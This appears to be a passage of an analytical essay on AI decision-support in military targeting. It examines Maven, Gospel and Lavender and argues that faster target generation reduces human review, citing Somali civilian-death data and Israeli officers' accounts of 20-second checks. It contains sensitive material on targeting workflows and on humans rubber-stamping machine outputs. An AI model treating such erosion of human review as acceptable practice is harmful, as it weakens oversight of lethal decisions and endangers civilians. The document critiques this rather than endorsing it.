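The law does little to stop the number of strikes from growing. Israeli legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) stress in *Programmed to Obey* that the law of war permits force against lawful targets but never requires it. An army may leave a lawful target alone for any reason or none. They see this freedom as part of what keeps war humane, and it is central to their case against weapons that attack without human control.

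In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) draws on another article with Shany to argue that armies have spared lawful targets for moral and practical reasons, but also because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Decision-support software removes much of that last restraint. A human team might find 100 lawful targets in a year, Shereshevsky writes, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, an increase by a factor of about 180. With the same staff, even if preparation became instant, reviews could stay at their old length only if they had previously taken up no more than about half of one per cent of staff time.

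Suppose two fighters keep their rifles in a shed outside a town. A staff that can handle ten targets a week will choose the rocket workshop and ignore the shed, so nobody has to argue for sparing it. A staff that can handle 100 may review the shed too. The reviewer finds that it is a military objective, that the expected harm is a broken window next door, and that the attack is lawful. These findings may all be correct. But after hundreds of such decisions, the town has lost far more buildings, and probably more people, than it would have at ten targets a week, even if every attack was lawful.

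Longer legal reviews wouldn't prevent this, because the reviewer's question is whether this attack is lawful, and whether the army needs to make it is for the commander. Shay saw the same difficulty with drones and concluded that case-by-case approval was no longer enough. Shay's remedy was to limit civilian deaths for a given area and period, and to stop commanders from launching further missions once they reached the limit. (Shereshevsky prefers to tighten the proportionality rule itself for strikes that rely on such software.)

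It is uncertain how much restraint scarcity ever provided. Shereshevsky calls the argument theoretical and leaves open whether a state without such software would strike just as widely in a bitter urban war, to the extent its people could manage. Air forces in the Second World War destroyed whole cities without preparing a target folder for each building. Shany and Shereshevsky also warn against blaming software too quickly for the number of civilian deaths in Gaza. They list anger and vengeance, loose readings of the law, and the presence of fighters among the population as other possible causes.

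A shortage of properly prepared targets can also lower the standard of evidence without reducing the number of strikes, as in Mimran's account of officers who settled for weaker intelligence. A commander determined to make 50 strikes a week, with a staff that can properly prepare only 10, may make the other 40 on thin evidence. Slow preparation therefore restrains an army only if the army refuses to strike without a complete target folder.

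### When something else limits the strikes

The argument that software leads to closer review is strongest where staff time never limited the number of strikes. Suppose the air force in the example has aircraft for only 12 strikes a week. The staff can then spend 100/12 − 1 hours, or 7 hours and 20 minutes, reviewing each target. Even if they prepare 50 candidates and review only the best 12, they have 50 hours left for review, or 4 hours and 10 minutes per target, which is still twice the old standard.

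Munitions can set a similar limit, though perhaps less often than one would expect. *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that American forces used about a third of their Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles and about half of their PrSM ballistic missiles in the 2026 war against Iran. They still had large stocks of JDAM guided bombs, which are as precise and powerful as those cruise missiles but must be dropped from much closer. A shortage of missiles therefore limits strikes while enemy air defences keep aircraft away, but matters much less afterwards. A companion CSIS analysis, *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, found that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran war. An army short of every kind of bomb, by contrast, has more reason to choose each target carefully.

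A government or commander can also set the limit by policy, which could be Shay's ceiling on civilian deaths, a fixed quota of strikes, or a minimum review time for each target. If every target must have two hours of staff review, the staff in the example can't handle more than 33 targets, however good the software. If every target must also have four hours of a lawyer's time, the limit is ten, and the army has to hire more lawyers before it can strike more often. Unlike the limit set by the number of aircraft, these limits hold only as long as commanders keep following the rules under pressure.

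Another favourable case is a finite target list. If the aim is to cut the seven bridges over a river, faster software cannot add more targets. Once the folders are complete, the best use of the saved time is to check them again or look for an hour when the bridges are empty. Lists of suspected fighters, or of buildings that fighters use, can keep growing. According to the NZ Herald, the bombing of Gaza after the attack of 7 October 2023 depleted a stock of targets that Israel had compiled over years, and Gospel then quickly supplied hundreds more, which allowed the campaign to continue without a break.

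The length of such a list depends partly on a cut-off. Sylvia explains that identification software typically gives a likelihood, and that somebody has to decide how high it must be before a person or building counts as a possible target. Lowering the cut-off makes the list longer and the average case on it weaker, so reviewers have less time for each case even though the cases need more. An army that wanted closer review could get some of it by raising the cut-off, which would shorten the list and strengthen the average case.

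Finally, review staff can grow along with output. An army that turns some of the analyst posts it saves into legal and civilian-harm posts can handle more targets and still examine each one as closely. The little evidence on this from the United States is indirect but discouraging. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reported that the Trump administration wanted to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and needed Congress to repeal the law that requires it. The centre develops training and doctrine and doesn't clear individual strikes, so closing it would not reduce the time available for reviewing them. But the plan suggests the administration did not intend to spend more on this kind of work.

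### Whether time and information improve judgement

If the saved time does reach the reviewers, they will surely judge better, up to a point. But the ninth hour spent on a folder will probably help less than the first, and better information can sometimes make up for a shorter review. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one proposed target in ten is unsound and each hour of review catches half of the unsound targets that remain. With 10 targets a week and two-hour reviews, a quarter of the unsound targets pass review, so the army makes one mistaken strike every four weeks. If the software halves the share of unsound proposals, but the number of targets rises to 50 a week and each review falls to one hour, there are 2.5 unsound targets a week and half of them pass review. The army then makes five mistaken strikes every four weeks.

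The army now makes five mistaken strikes every four weeks, but the share of proposed targets that end in a mistaken strike is still 2.5 per cent. A spokesperson could fairly say that the quality of targeting had not fallen, even though people in the town now face five times as many mistaken strikes.

Jessica Dorsey, a law scholar at Utrecht University, raises a different concern, that numerical estimates can displace the judgement they are meant to inform. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), she and Luke Moffett write that proportionality depends on context and can't be quantified, and that algorithms handle such context poorly without making this apparent to their users.

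The forecast of ten casualties in the flats across from the rocket workshop shows how this might happen. The estimate puts a number on the expected harm but not on the military advantage, so the harm looks more factual. The ten then becomes an anchor, a first figure that pulls later judgements towards it. An analyst who hears that refugee families have moved into the flats may adjust the estimate to 12 when nobody knows the right number. A threshold makes matters worse. American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan worked with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which they needed higher-level approval. This value determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. But if the cut-off is 15, a busy staff may see ten and move on without closer review.

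The step lost is often a precaution, such as striking the workshop by day, which would cut the estimate from ten casualties to four. Dorsey argues that states increasingly go straight to the proportionality question and accept a certain level of harm, when they should first take the slower steps that would avoid it. On this view, extra review time does little good if staff spend it refining the estimate of ten casualties instead of asking why the attack has to happen at night.

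The objection applies to a way of using estimates, and even Dorsey and Moffett do not say that armies should never use AI. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) takes a similar position. Armies may consult such systems to identify targets, choose weapons and estimate collateral damage, but in decisions that the law assigns to people, the output may only inform human judgement, not replace it.

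The usual reply is that human judgement without such aids is not very good either, and some evidence supports this. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how people apply the proportionality rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, where Sulitzeanu-Kenan is a researcher, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers, and laypeople. The experts and officers responded to the factors that ought to matter, which laypeople did not do well. But neither the experts nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. A later paper on the philosophical side of these results, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer any practical guidance. Shany and Shereshevsky add that commanders may also rely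 too much on human intelligence officers.

This reply shows that there was no earlier period of reliable human judgement to protect. It does less to show that estimates help, because the experts disagreed about how many civilian deaths an attack could justify, and a better forecast of the deaths doesn't settle that question. A fixed threshold would make decisions more uniform, but it can be too high in every case, and Dorsey's objection applies most strongly to this use of numbers. Estimates are easier to defend when staff use them to compare ways of carrying out the same attack, because staff can tell that four casualties are better than ten without deciding how many would be excessive.

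Even reviewers who have plenty of time and use every number wisely can judge only what reaches them. Talbert calls this problem the triage trap: software sorts the material before anyone looks at it, the commander sees a single "best" target, and the alternatives never appear on the screen. This differs from automation bias, in which people see the alternatives but give the machine's suggestion too much weight. A lawyer could spend nine hours on the workshop folder and still not learn that there was a second, emptier workshop outside the town, or that the system had classed a carpenter's invoices as irrelevant.

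Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team used AI to search a hotel's surveillance footage for a particular person. The man left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches elsewhere. An analyst rewound the recording by hand and recognised the man's uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that he had gone. Besides time, the analyst needed a reason to doubt the ranking and access to the low-ranked footage. Talbert offers the story as an illustration, not as proof. Human staffs have always filtered what commanders see too, but a commander can ask a colleague what they left out and why.

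Some of Talbert's remedies would use the saved time for closer review. Armies could require systems to show competing explanations, other possible targets and their own uncertainty. Analysts could record a first judgement before they see the software's confidence score, and whoever authorises the strike could state in one sentence why this target qualifies now. Designers could make it as easy to question a target as to approve it, since people will mostly approve if that takes one click and objecting takes five. Each of these steps takes minutes that an army could otherwise spend on the next target, and Talbert expects units under pressure to find ways around them.

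## What figures from the US Maven programme show

More figures are public for the US Maven programme than for Gospel or Lavender, so Maven offers a better chance to see where saved time goes. Its budget is still secret, though. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, Kraus (2026) writes that reporters' freedom-of-information requests have not applied to Maven for years. The few public figures cover output, staffing and civilian deaths, but not how long Americans spend reviewing a target or how many targets they reject.

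### From drone video to managing targets

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, approved Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the programme until late 2021, wanted software that would mark objects on the screen to show people where to look. Work wanted it in the field by the end of the year, and the team installed it in Somalia. According to Kraus, the special operators there found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later got some use out of it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

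At that stage Maven did one small part of an analyst's job. It could point out a lorry beside the rocket workshop, but it couldn't connect the lorry with an intercepted call or suggest a weapon. Google, an early partner, left the project after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir, a data company, then built the platform now called Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe the system's map, on which yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue ones mark places that nobody may strike. A user can pick a yellow box, compare the aircraft or guns within reach, send the request up the chain of command, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer,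 said that people used to move detections between eight or nine separate systems by hand.

Cukor has given the most useful figure on how staff spent their time before Maven. In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, he said that people spent "like 3 percent of our time" analysing data because gathering it took the other 97. If he is roughly right, this helps the case for the software, because cutting collection time by only a tenth would free enough hours to more than quadruple the time spent on analysis. But his estimate was offhand, and he counts working out what the enemy is doing as analysis, so legal review must have taken less than 3 per cent of these people's time.

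The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Corps used it to find "points of interest" for the Ukrainians, which often included the location and elevation of a possible target. On some days it passed on 70, and on the busiest day 267, an average of about one every five and a half minutes. The Ukrainians carried out the attacks, so these are counts of suggestions, not approved attacks.

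In February 2024 the United States used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that, according to Central Command's chief technology officer, people double-checked its output. A staff could have examined every target at length for that number of strikes, but the officer did not say what double-checking involved. By May 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences.

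### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figure about Maven, that 20 people did the work of 2,000, also concerns the XVIII Airborne Corps. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco writes that the Corps "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq, a cell many consider the most efficient in US military history.

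The Corps did this in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, not in combat. The series begins with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Soldiers rehearse the whole process, including narrowing a list of possible targets to the lawful ones. But no civilian's life depends on whether they get that step right, and the enemy in an exercise has not had months to hide among a real population.

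Probasco also doesn't specify whether the Corps matched the old cell's "performance" in targets per day, speed on each target or accuracy, and cites no source for the comparison. The study is about how the army bought and developed the software, and it deliberately leaves out operational details. CSET wrote it under an agreement with the Corps, which supplied data and access. The date is uncertain too, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the result in 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. And the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which may include many who worked for it only part of the time. The ratio of 100 to one is best treated as a rough sign of a very large reduction in staff.

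If it's exact anyway, and matching performance means handling as many targets, staff time per target fell to 1 per cent of what it had been. Human review could then have stayed as long as before only if it had taken up no more than 1 per cent of the staff's time. Cukor's estimate makes this look doubtful. If 2,000 people spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they did as much analysis as 60 people doing it full time. A team of 20 can't match that even if it does nothing else, so on these assumptions human analysis per target must have fallen by at least two thirds. The software may have done some of that analysis well, and Cukor may not have had the 2003 cell in mind. But taken together, the two figures that best show Maven's efficiency suggest less human attention per target.

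In this comparison, the Corps handled the same work with fewer people, as far as anyone can tell, and nothing in the study suggests that each target got a closer look. The Corps could have cut fewer staff. A cell of 100 would still have been 95 per cent smaller than the old one, and it would have had five times as many staff-hours for each target as the cell of 20.

The army had reasons for this choice, since trained analysts are scarce and other headquarters need them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list lower manpower, speed and flexibility among the benefits of such software. In their case studies of ammunition supply and air operations planning, they expect armed forces to get these benefits "while maintaining quality and human judgement". This is a more modest claim than the one supporters make about legal review, because it would keep judgement at its present level and move the freed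 staff to other work.

Armies can also use the staff time they save to carry out more strikes. In written testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026) said that Maven and a companion platform helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war against Iran, whereas in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people". That need for people was part of the scarcity that, in Shereshevsky's view, used to restrain armies.

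Some evidence suggests that soldiers examined the software's output. Probasco reports that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped, and that soldiers worked with developers to fix a model that did worse as the weather changed. The special operators in Somalia had disconnected the system altogether. But in these cases people were judging whether a tool worked, which is easier when it makes obvious mistakes. A reviewer has less reason to check the next identification closely after seeing the software identify 200 lorries correctly.

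The Corps' commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the programme's leaders by the efficiency of targeting rather than by whether they met development deadlines. This was probably a wise way to build useful software, and Probasco counts it among the reasons for success. It also gave the developers a strong incentive to make targeting faster, but no comparable incentive to give the reviewer more time.

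### A thousand decisions an hour

Probasco writes that army leaders next hoped to use Maven to let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in one hour, choosing and dismissing targets. One person making all of those decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people shared the work and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if every target needed a second opinion.

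These averages may be misleading, because the goal counts dismissals too. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 candidates are burnt-out vehicles or software errors that an analyst can reject in one second each. Rejecting them takes about 16 minutes of one person's time, which leaves the team of 20 almost 24 minutes of staff time for each of the remaining 50, though it still has to finish them all within the hour. So a staff could meet the goal and still give some thought to each serious candidate. If 500 are serious, the team has less than two and a half minutes of staff time for each. The army has not said which mix it expects, or what makes a decision high-quality.

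In May 2025 army leaders were still "trying to leverage" the system to reach the goal, according to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then ran much of Maven (Breaking Defense, 2025). He added that in a recent exercise one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it "from hours to minutes". Legal review normally happens within that time, so unless the staff had settled the legal questions in advance, the review must also have taken only minutes.

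Some of the reported times cover steps that involve no human judgement. Cogbill, a general in the Corps, told reporters in 2024 that a "target pass" now took less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET. If a pass is the handover of a target from one unit to another, as the name suggests, doing it faster does not reduce scrutiny. Searching satellite images faster does not reduce it either. Short times for the whole process are more worrying because they leave so little time for anyone to object.

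Later estimates are higher. According to GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed Manson, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day with them. The higher rate would average one target about every 17 seconds over a full day. These figures describe capacity, so we can't infer from them how many targets were attacked, and the outlet does not say how many people shared the work. Manson worries that the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

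CSIS cites an anonymous official in Manson's book who put the gain from language models at fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If both figures are right and the gains multiply, targeting became 50 times as fast. On Cukor's figures, a staff of constant size that used all of this speed to handle 50 times as many targets would have less time to analyse each one than before. Even if collecting data took no time, this would happen once the number of targets rose above about 33 times the old number.

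CSIS is more optimistic. It argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people still validate the AI's labels and the interface makes this quick and straightforward. Even if both points are true, they don't establish rigour, because a quick check can be thorough or careless. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe the rapid rhythm of agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions.

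The officer may only have been confirming that a box on the screen contained a lorry, which can reasonably be done in a second or two. Accepting a detection is not the same as approving an attack, but later reviewers may give it more weight than it deserves. The commander may receive a file stating that a human analyst has verified the target, when the analyst verified only that it was a lorry.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

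If Maven helped people judge targets better, we might expect strikes to harm fewer civilians. A November 2026 investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), tested this in Somalia by comparing the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. The data came from Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes and published its own version as *Maven's dawn* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

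| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

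The rise per strike, from one in seven to one in five, is also less certain because it rests on about nine of 64 strikes in one period and about 31 of 153 in the other. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the risk to civilians had stayed the same. The rise may well be real, but the data from these two periods aren't enough to establish it.

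A rival explanation is that President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in March 2017, when he declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that for most of the Obama years, the military could target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they threatened the United States. After the declaration, it could kill anyone it judged to be a member, and military and intelligence agencies had to coordinate less before a strike. Less coordination probably meant that fewer people checked each target. If so, scrutiny fell because of a political decision, before Maven reached the country.

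The comparison is harder to interpret because the looser rules came about nine months before the software. More than a third of the "before" period already fell under them, and strikes had surged by April 2017. Comparing those nine months with the nine after Maven's arrival would be more informative, since the looser rules applied to both. Bot Mutiny notes that the administration also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors, so even this comparison would not isolate the software's effect.

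The operators' early opinion of Maven further weakens the case against it, because if they had disconnected the software, it cannot have caused the strikes they carried out at that time. Nobody has published when they began to rely on it, or for which strikes. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and writes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

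Counts of civilian deaths also differ by source. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites the research institute New America, which counted between 6 and 31 civilians killed in 219 strikes during Trump's first term. The Airwars minimum for two years is more than twice New America's maximum for four. This gap would matter less for a comparison over time if the same people had counted in the same way throughout, but they didn't quite do so. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The earlier period falls entirely within those years, but the later one extends almost to the end of 2019.

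US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, has given far lower figures than either group. The Intercept (2020) reported that the command acknowledged only two civilian deaths from hundreds of air strikes and raids over more than a decade. Those two, a woman and a child, died in an attack near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. The command first announced that the attack had killed five terrorists and no civilians, and admitted the civilian deaths a year later (The Intercept, 2019). Its own documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but the command acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year. Official figures this low can't show whether Maven made strikes safer or more dangerous.

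The investigation includes no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. In the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes, the spokesperson did not dispute the Somali figures.

Even a perfect count of civilian deaths would measure scrutiny only indirectly. Suppose a reviewer spends two hours on a house where a fighter is staying and concludes that there is a small chance that children are inside. The reviewer would stop the strike under the old rules but let it go ahead under the new ones. The review is equally careful in both cases, but children may die in the second. The toll per strike can also rise because fighters move from the bush into towns or crews use larger bombs. A strike on a remote camp may harm no civilians even if the review was careless.

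The Airwars data contain no sign that strikes became safer for civilians in the first two years after Maven reached Somalia. This finding bears on the supporters' case, but it is limited. It isn't surprising given how poor the early software was, and we can learn little from it about the version in use today. Bot Mutiny cites Manson's finding that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain. By 2024, Whitworth was claiming that his agency's models equalled or surpassed people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues.

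### The vehicle at Barisha

A strike in Syria followed a correct detection by Maven's software. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound, but the software detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Manson revealed the software's role only in 2026, and Shabibi connected it with what a survivor had told the American broadcaster NPR.

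The survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from work at an olive press. Helicopters hit their vehicle and killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven gave the commander better information and civilians died as a result. The software found a vehicle, but its output didn't show whether the men inside were fighters coming to help Baghdadi or labourers with coffee and pumpkin seeds. Someone had to judge that during a raid, when fighters in the vehicle would have endangered soldiers on the ground. Faster detection can give people more time for such judgements, but it also adds targets that they would not otherwise have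 had to judge.

Some of Maven's developers believe that more detection would save lives. Kraus reports that one of them argued the ten civilians killed in the Kabul drone strike of August 2021 would have survived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. He may be right, but software that only marks vehicles would not have shown the crew that they were wrong about the driver. In the Barisha case, the public still doesn't know how long the commander had to decide, or whether anyone tried to find out who was in the vehicle before the helicopters fired.

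## What people involved reported about review in Gaza

Nobody has published review times for Maven, but people who checked targets during the war in Gaza have told reporters how long the checks took. Nearly all of them spoke anonymously because soldiers aren't allowed to discuss such matters in public, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said. The commanders who have spoken openly talked mostly about the number of targets produced.

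### Fifty targets a year, then a hundred a day

The best-known figures come from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. He gave them in a 2023 interview that +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quoted in November of that year. Kochavi said there had been times when the army created 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 11-day war of May 2021, once the army had switched on what he called a "machine" that uses AI, it got 100 new targets a day. Over a full year, that is an increase by a factor of

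100 × 365 ÷ 50 = 730

A staff of the same size could have spent as long on each review as before only if reviewing used to take less than about one minute of a 12-hour shift.

The factor exaggerates the change because Kochavi compared a slow period with the height of a war. At 50 targets a year, the army would have needed more than a century to prepare the at least 5,266 targets it struck in 2014. The staff had also grown by 2021, because Israel had set up its targeting directorate. A hundred targets a day would make 1,100 over the 11-day war, but *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) attributes only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that war to Gospel. The Washington Post reported a talk in which an Israeli intelligence commander said data science had helped the army hit 450. Perhaps the army switched the machine on late, reviewers rejected many of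 its suggestions, or the war ended before pilots got to them.

Figures for targets struck are more reliable because most come from the military. +972 Magazine collected the figures for the earlier campaigns and the first 35 days of the new war, and Brumfiel gives the total up to mid-December.

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
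| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 5 days | 5 | 2,687 | 537 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |
| 2023, to 14 December | 68 | more than 22,000 | about 320 |

Over the first five weeks, Israel struck targets three to four times as fast as in 2014 or 2021. An increase of that size doesn't have to shorten reviews, since the hypothetical staff that used to spend eight hours preparing each target and two reviewing it could have handled 3.3 times as many. Sustaining the pace for that long was new in 2023. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had run out of targets with military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021.

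### What the 20 seconds covered

The most quoted figure about review in Gaza comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to kill. The Guardian published a parallel report, but its text in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* explains that Abraham had shared the same six officers' testimony with the Guardian, so the report doesn't count as separate confirmation.

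According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. A senior officer called B. said he spent 20 seconds on each person the system had marked as a junior militant, and reviewed dozens a day. He used the time to check that the target was a man, which he could usually tell from the voice. Because the two groups have no women in their military wings, a woman's voice meant the system had probably made a mistake. B. did not have to look at the underlying intelligence or find out why Lavender had chosen the person. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

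So the 20 seconds covered one step, for one class of target. Other people or programs still had to find out when the man was at home, and B. said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. The 20-second check did not apply to senior commanders, whom officers considered worth their time, or to the buildings that Gospel suggested. But one man who had worked in the targeting directorate, describing work on those buildings, told +972 Magazine that there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced.

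About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people on Lavender's list and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining each case, in effect replacing thousands of individual reviews with one review of the system.

If the 90 per cent had held for all 37,000 people whom Lavender marked at its peak, about 3,700 of them would have had no such affiliation. There are two reasons to think the real number was higher. First, B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that at times the list then filled up with police and civil defence workers. A sample taken at one cut-off is a poor guide to the people added by a lower one. Second, the 90 per cent depended on whom the checkers counted as a Hamas operative. Someone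 who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted civil defence workers as correct hits.

B. said the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Listening for a man's voice could not catch this error.

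B. seems to have stopped after 20 seconds mainly because the procedure asked for nothing more, not because of his workload. By his own numbers, checking 50 targets at 20 seconds each would take less than 17 minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, he could have given each one more than nine minutes, though he surely had other duties. He said that the shortcut saved a lot of time, and that his superiors' demand in return was "Bring us more targets."

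Some officers defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", which is a serious point about the weeks after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Another source argued that verifying a target was worth an officer's time only if the man was a senior commander. This resembles the American argument that software lets a staff concentrate its review where it is needed most, but the staff here sorted targets by military importance rather than by the danger to civilians. Under the proportionality rule, a low-ranking fighter justifies less civilian harm than a commander does. A strike on a low-ranking fighter at home with his family is therefore often harder to judge, yet officers spent less time reviewing such strikes.

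The officers also disagreed about dates. One, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the permission to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and another source said the army began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks in, when ground troops entered Gaza. Practice may have differed between units, or some officers may have misremembered. Abraham's sources said the army was no longer producing junior targets in large numbers by the time he published in April 2024.

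### What the military replied

The Guardian published the Israeli military's full response in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people it may attack. It denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It gives the same review rules as in its longer statement of June 2024, under which analysts verify each target independently and staff assess each strike individually. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

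Other evidence supports parts of this reply. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Sixteen of its sources described databases, including Lavender, that list the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants, which is fairly close to the official description. But three people told The Washington Post that Lavender scored people by their likelihood of being militants. +972 Magazine also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an intelligence colonel, introduced only as Yoav, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people take the final decisions. This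 is hard to reconcile with the army's claim that it does not try to predict who is a terrorist.

The reply does not mention the 20 seconds or the sample. Abraham's sources say the army authorised them to skip the independent examination its directives require. Whether it did is the central factual dispute, and only internal orders could settle it.

### Checks that varied from unit to unit

Both sides may be describing real practices, because at least eight of the officers Kingsley cites said that the amount of verification depended on the unit. In some units, officers confirmed a man as a militant only after they had overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. In others, three officers said, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military told the New York Times that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

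The Washington Post found a similar spread, with analysts taking between three minutes and five hours to vet suggestions from Gospel and Lavender. Before the war, the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a suggestion from Lavender, but it reduced this to one when the war began. Someone familiar with the process said the army first "cut the work in half", which he thought acceptable in a war, but "then they sometimes cut all the work". A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the division responsible for Gaza sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's suggestions at all. Another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male, which B. had also told Abraham.

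These accounts strengthen Abraham's report, but less than three independent investigations normally would, because the sources are anonymous and some may have spoken to more than one newspaper. But the New York Times spoke to far more people than Abraham's six, and its finding that practice varied is more believable than a claim that every target got 20 seconds of review or that every target was examined carefully.

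The army may not have known how often analysts rejected targets in the years before 2021. Brumfiel cites a report on the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel. It found that developers had plenty of examples of targets with which to train Gospel, but none of what analysts had examined and rejected, because the army had not kept them. A system trained this way has not learned to tell a rocket workshop from a carpenter's workshop that looks like one. Blaise Misztal of the institute hoped that the army had fixed the problem by 2023.

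### Disputes within the intelligence service

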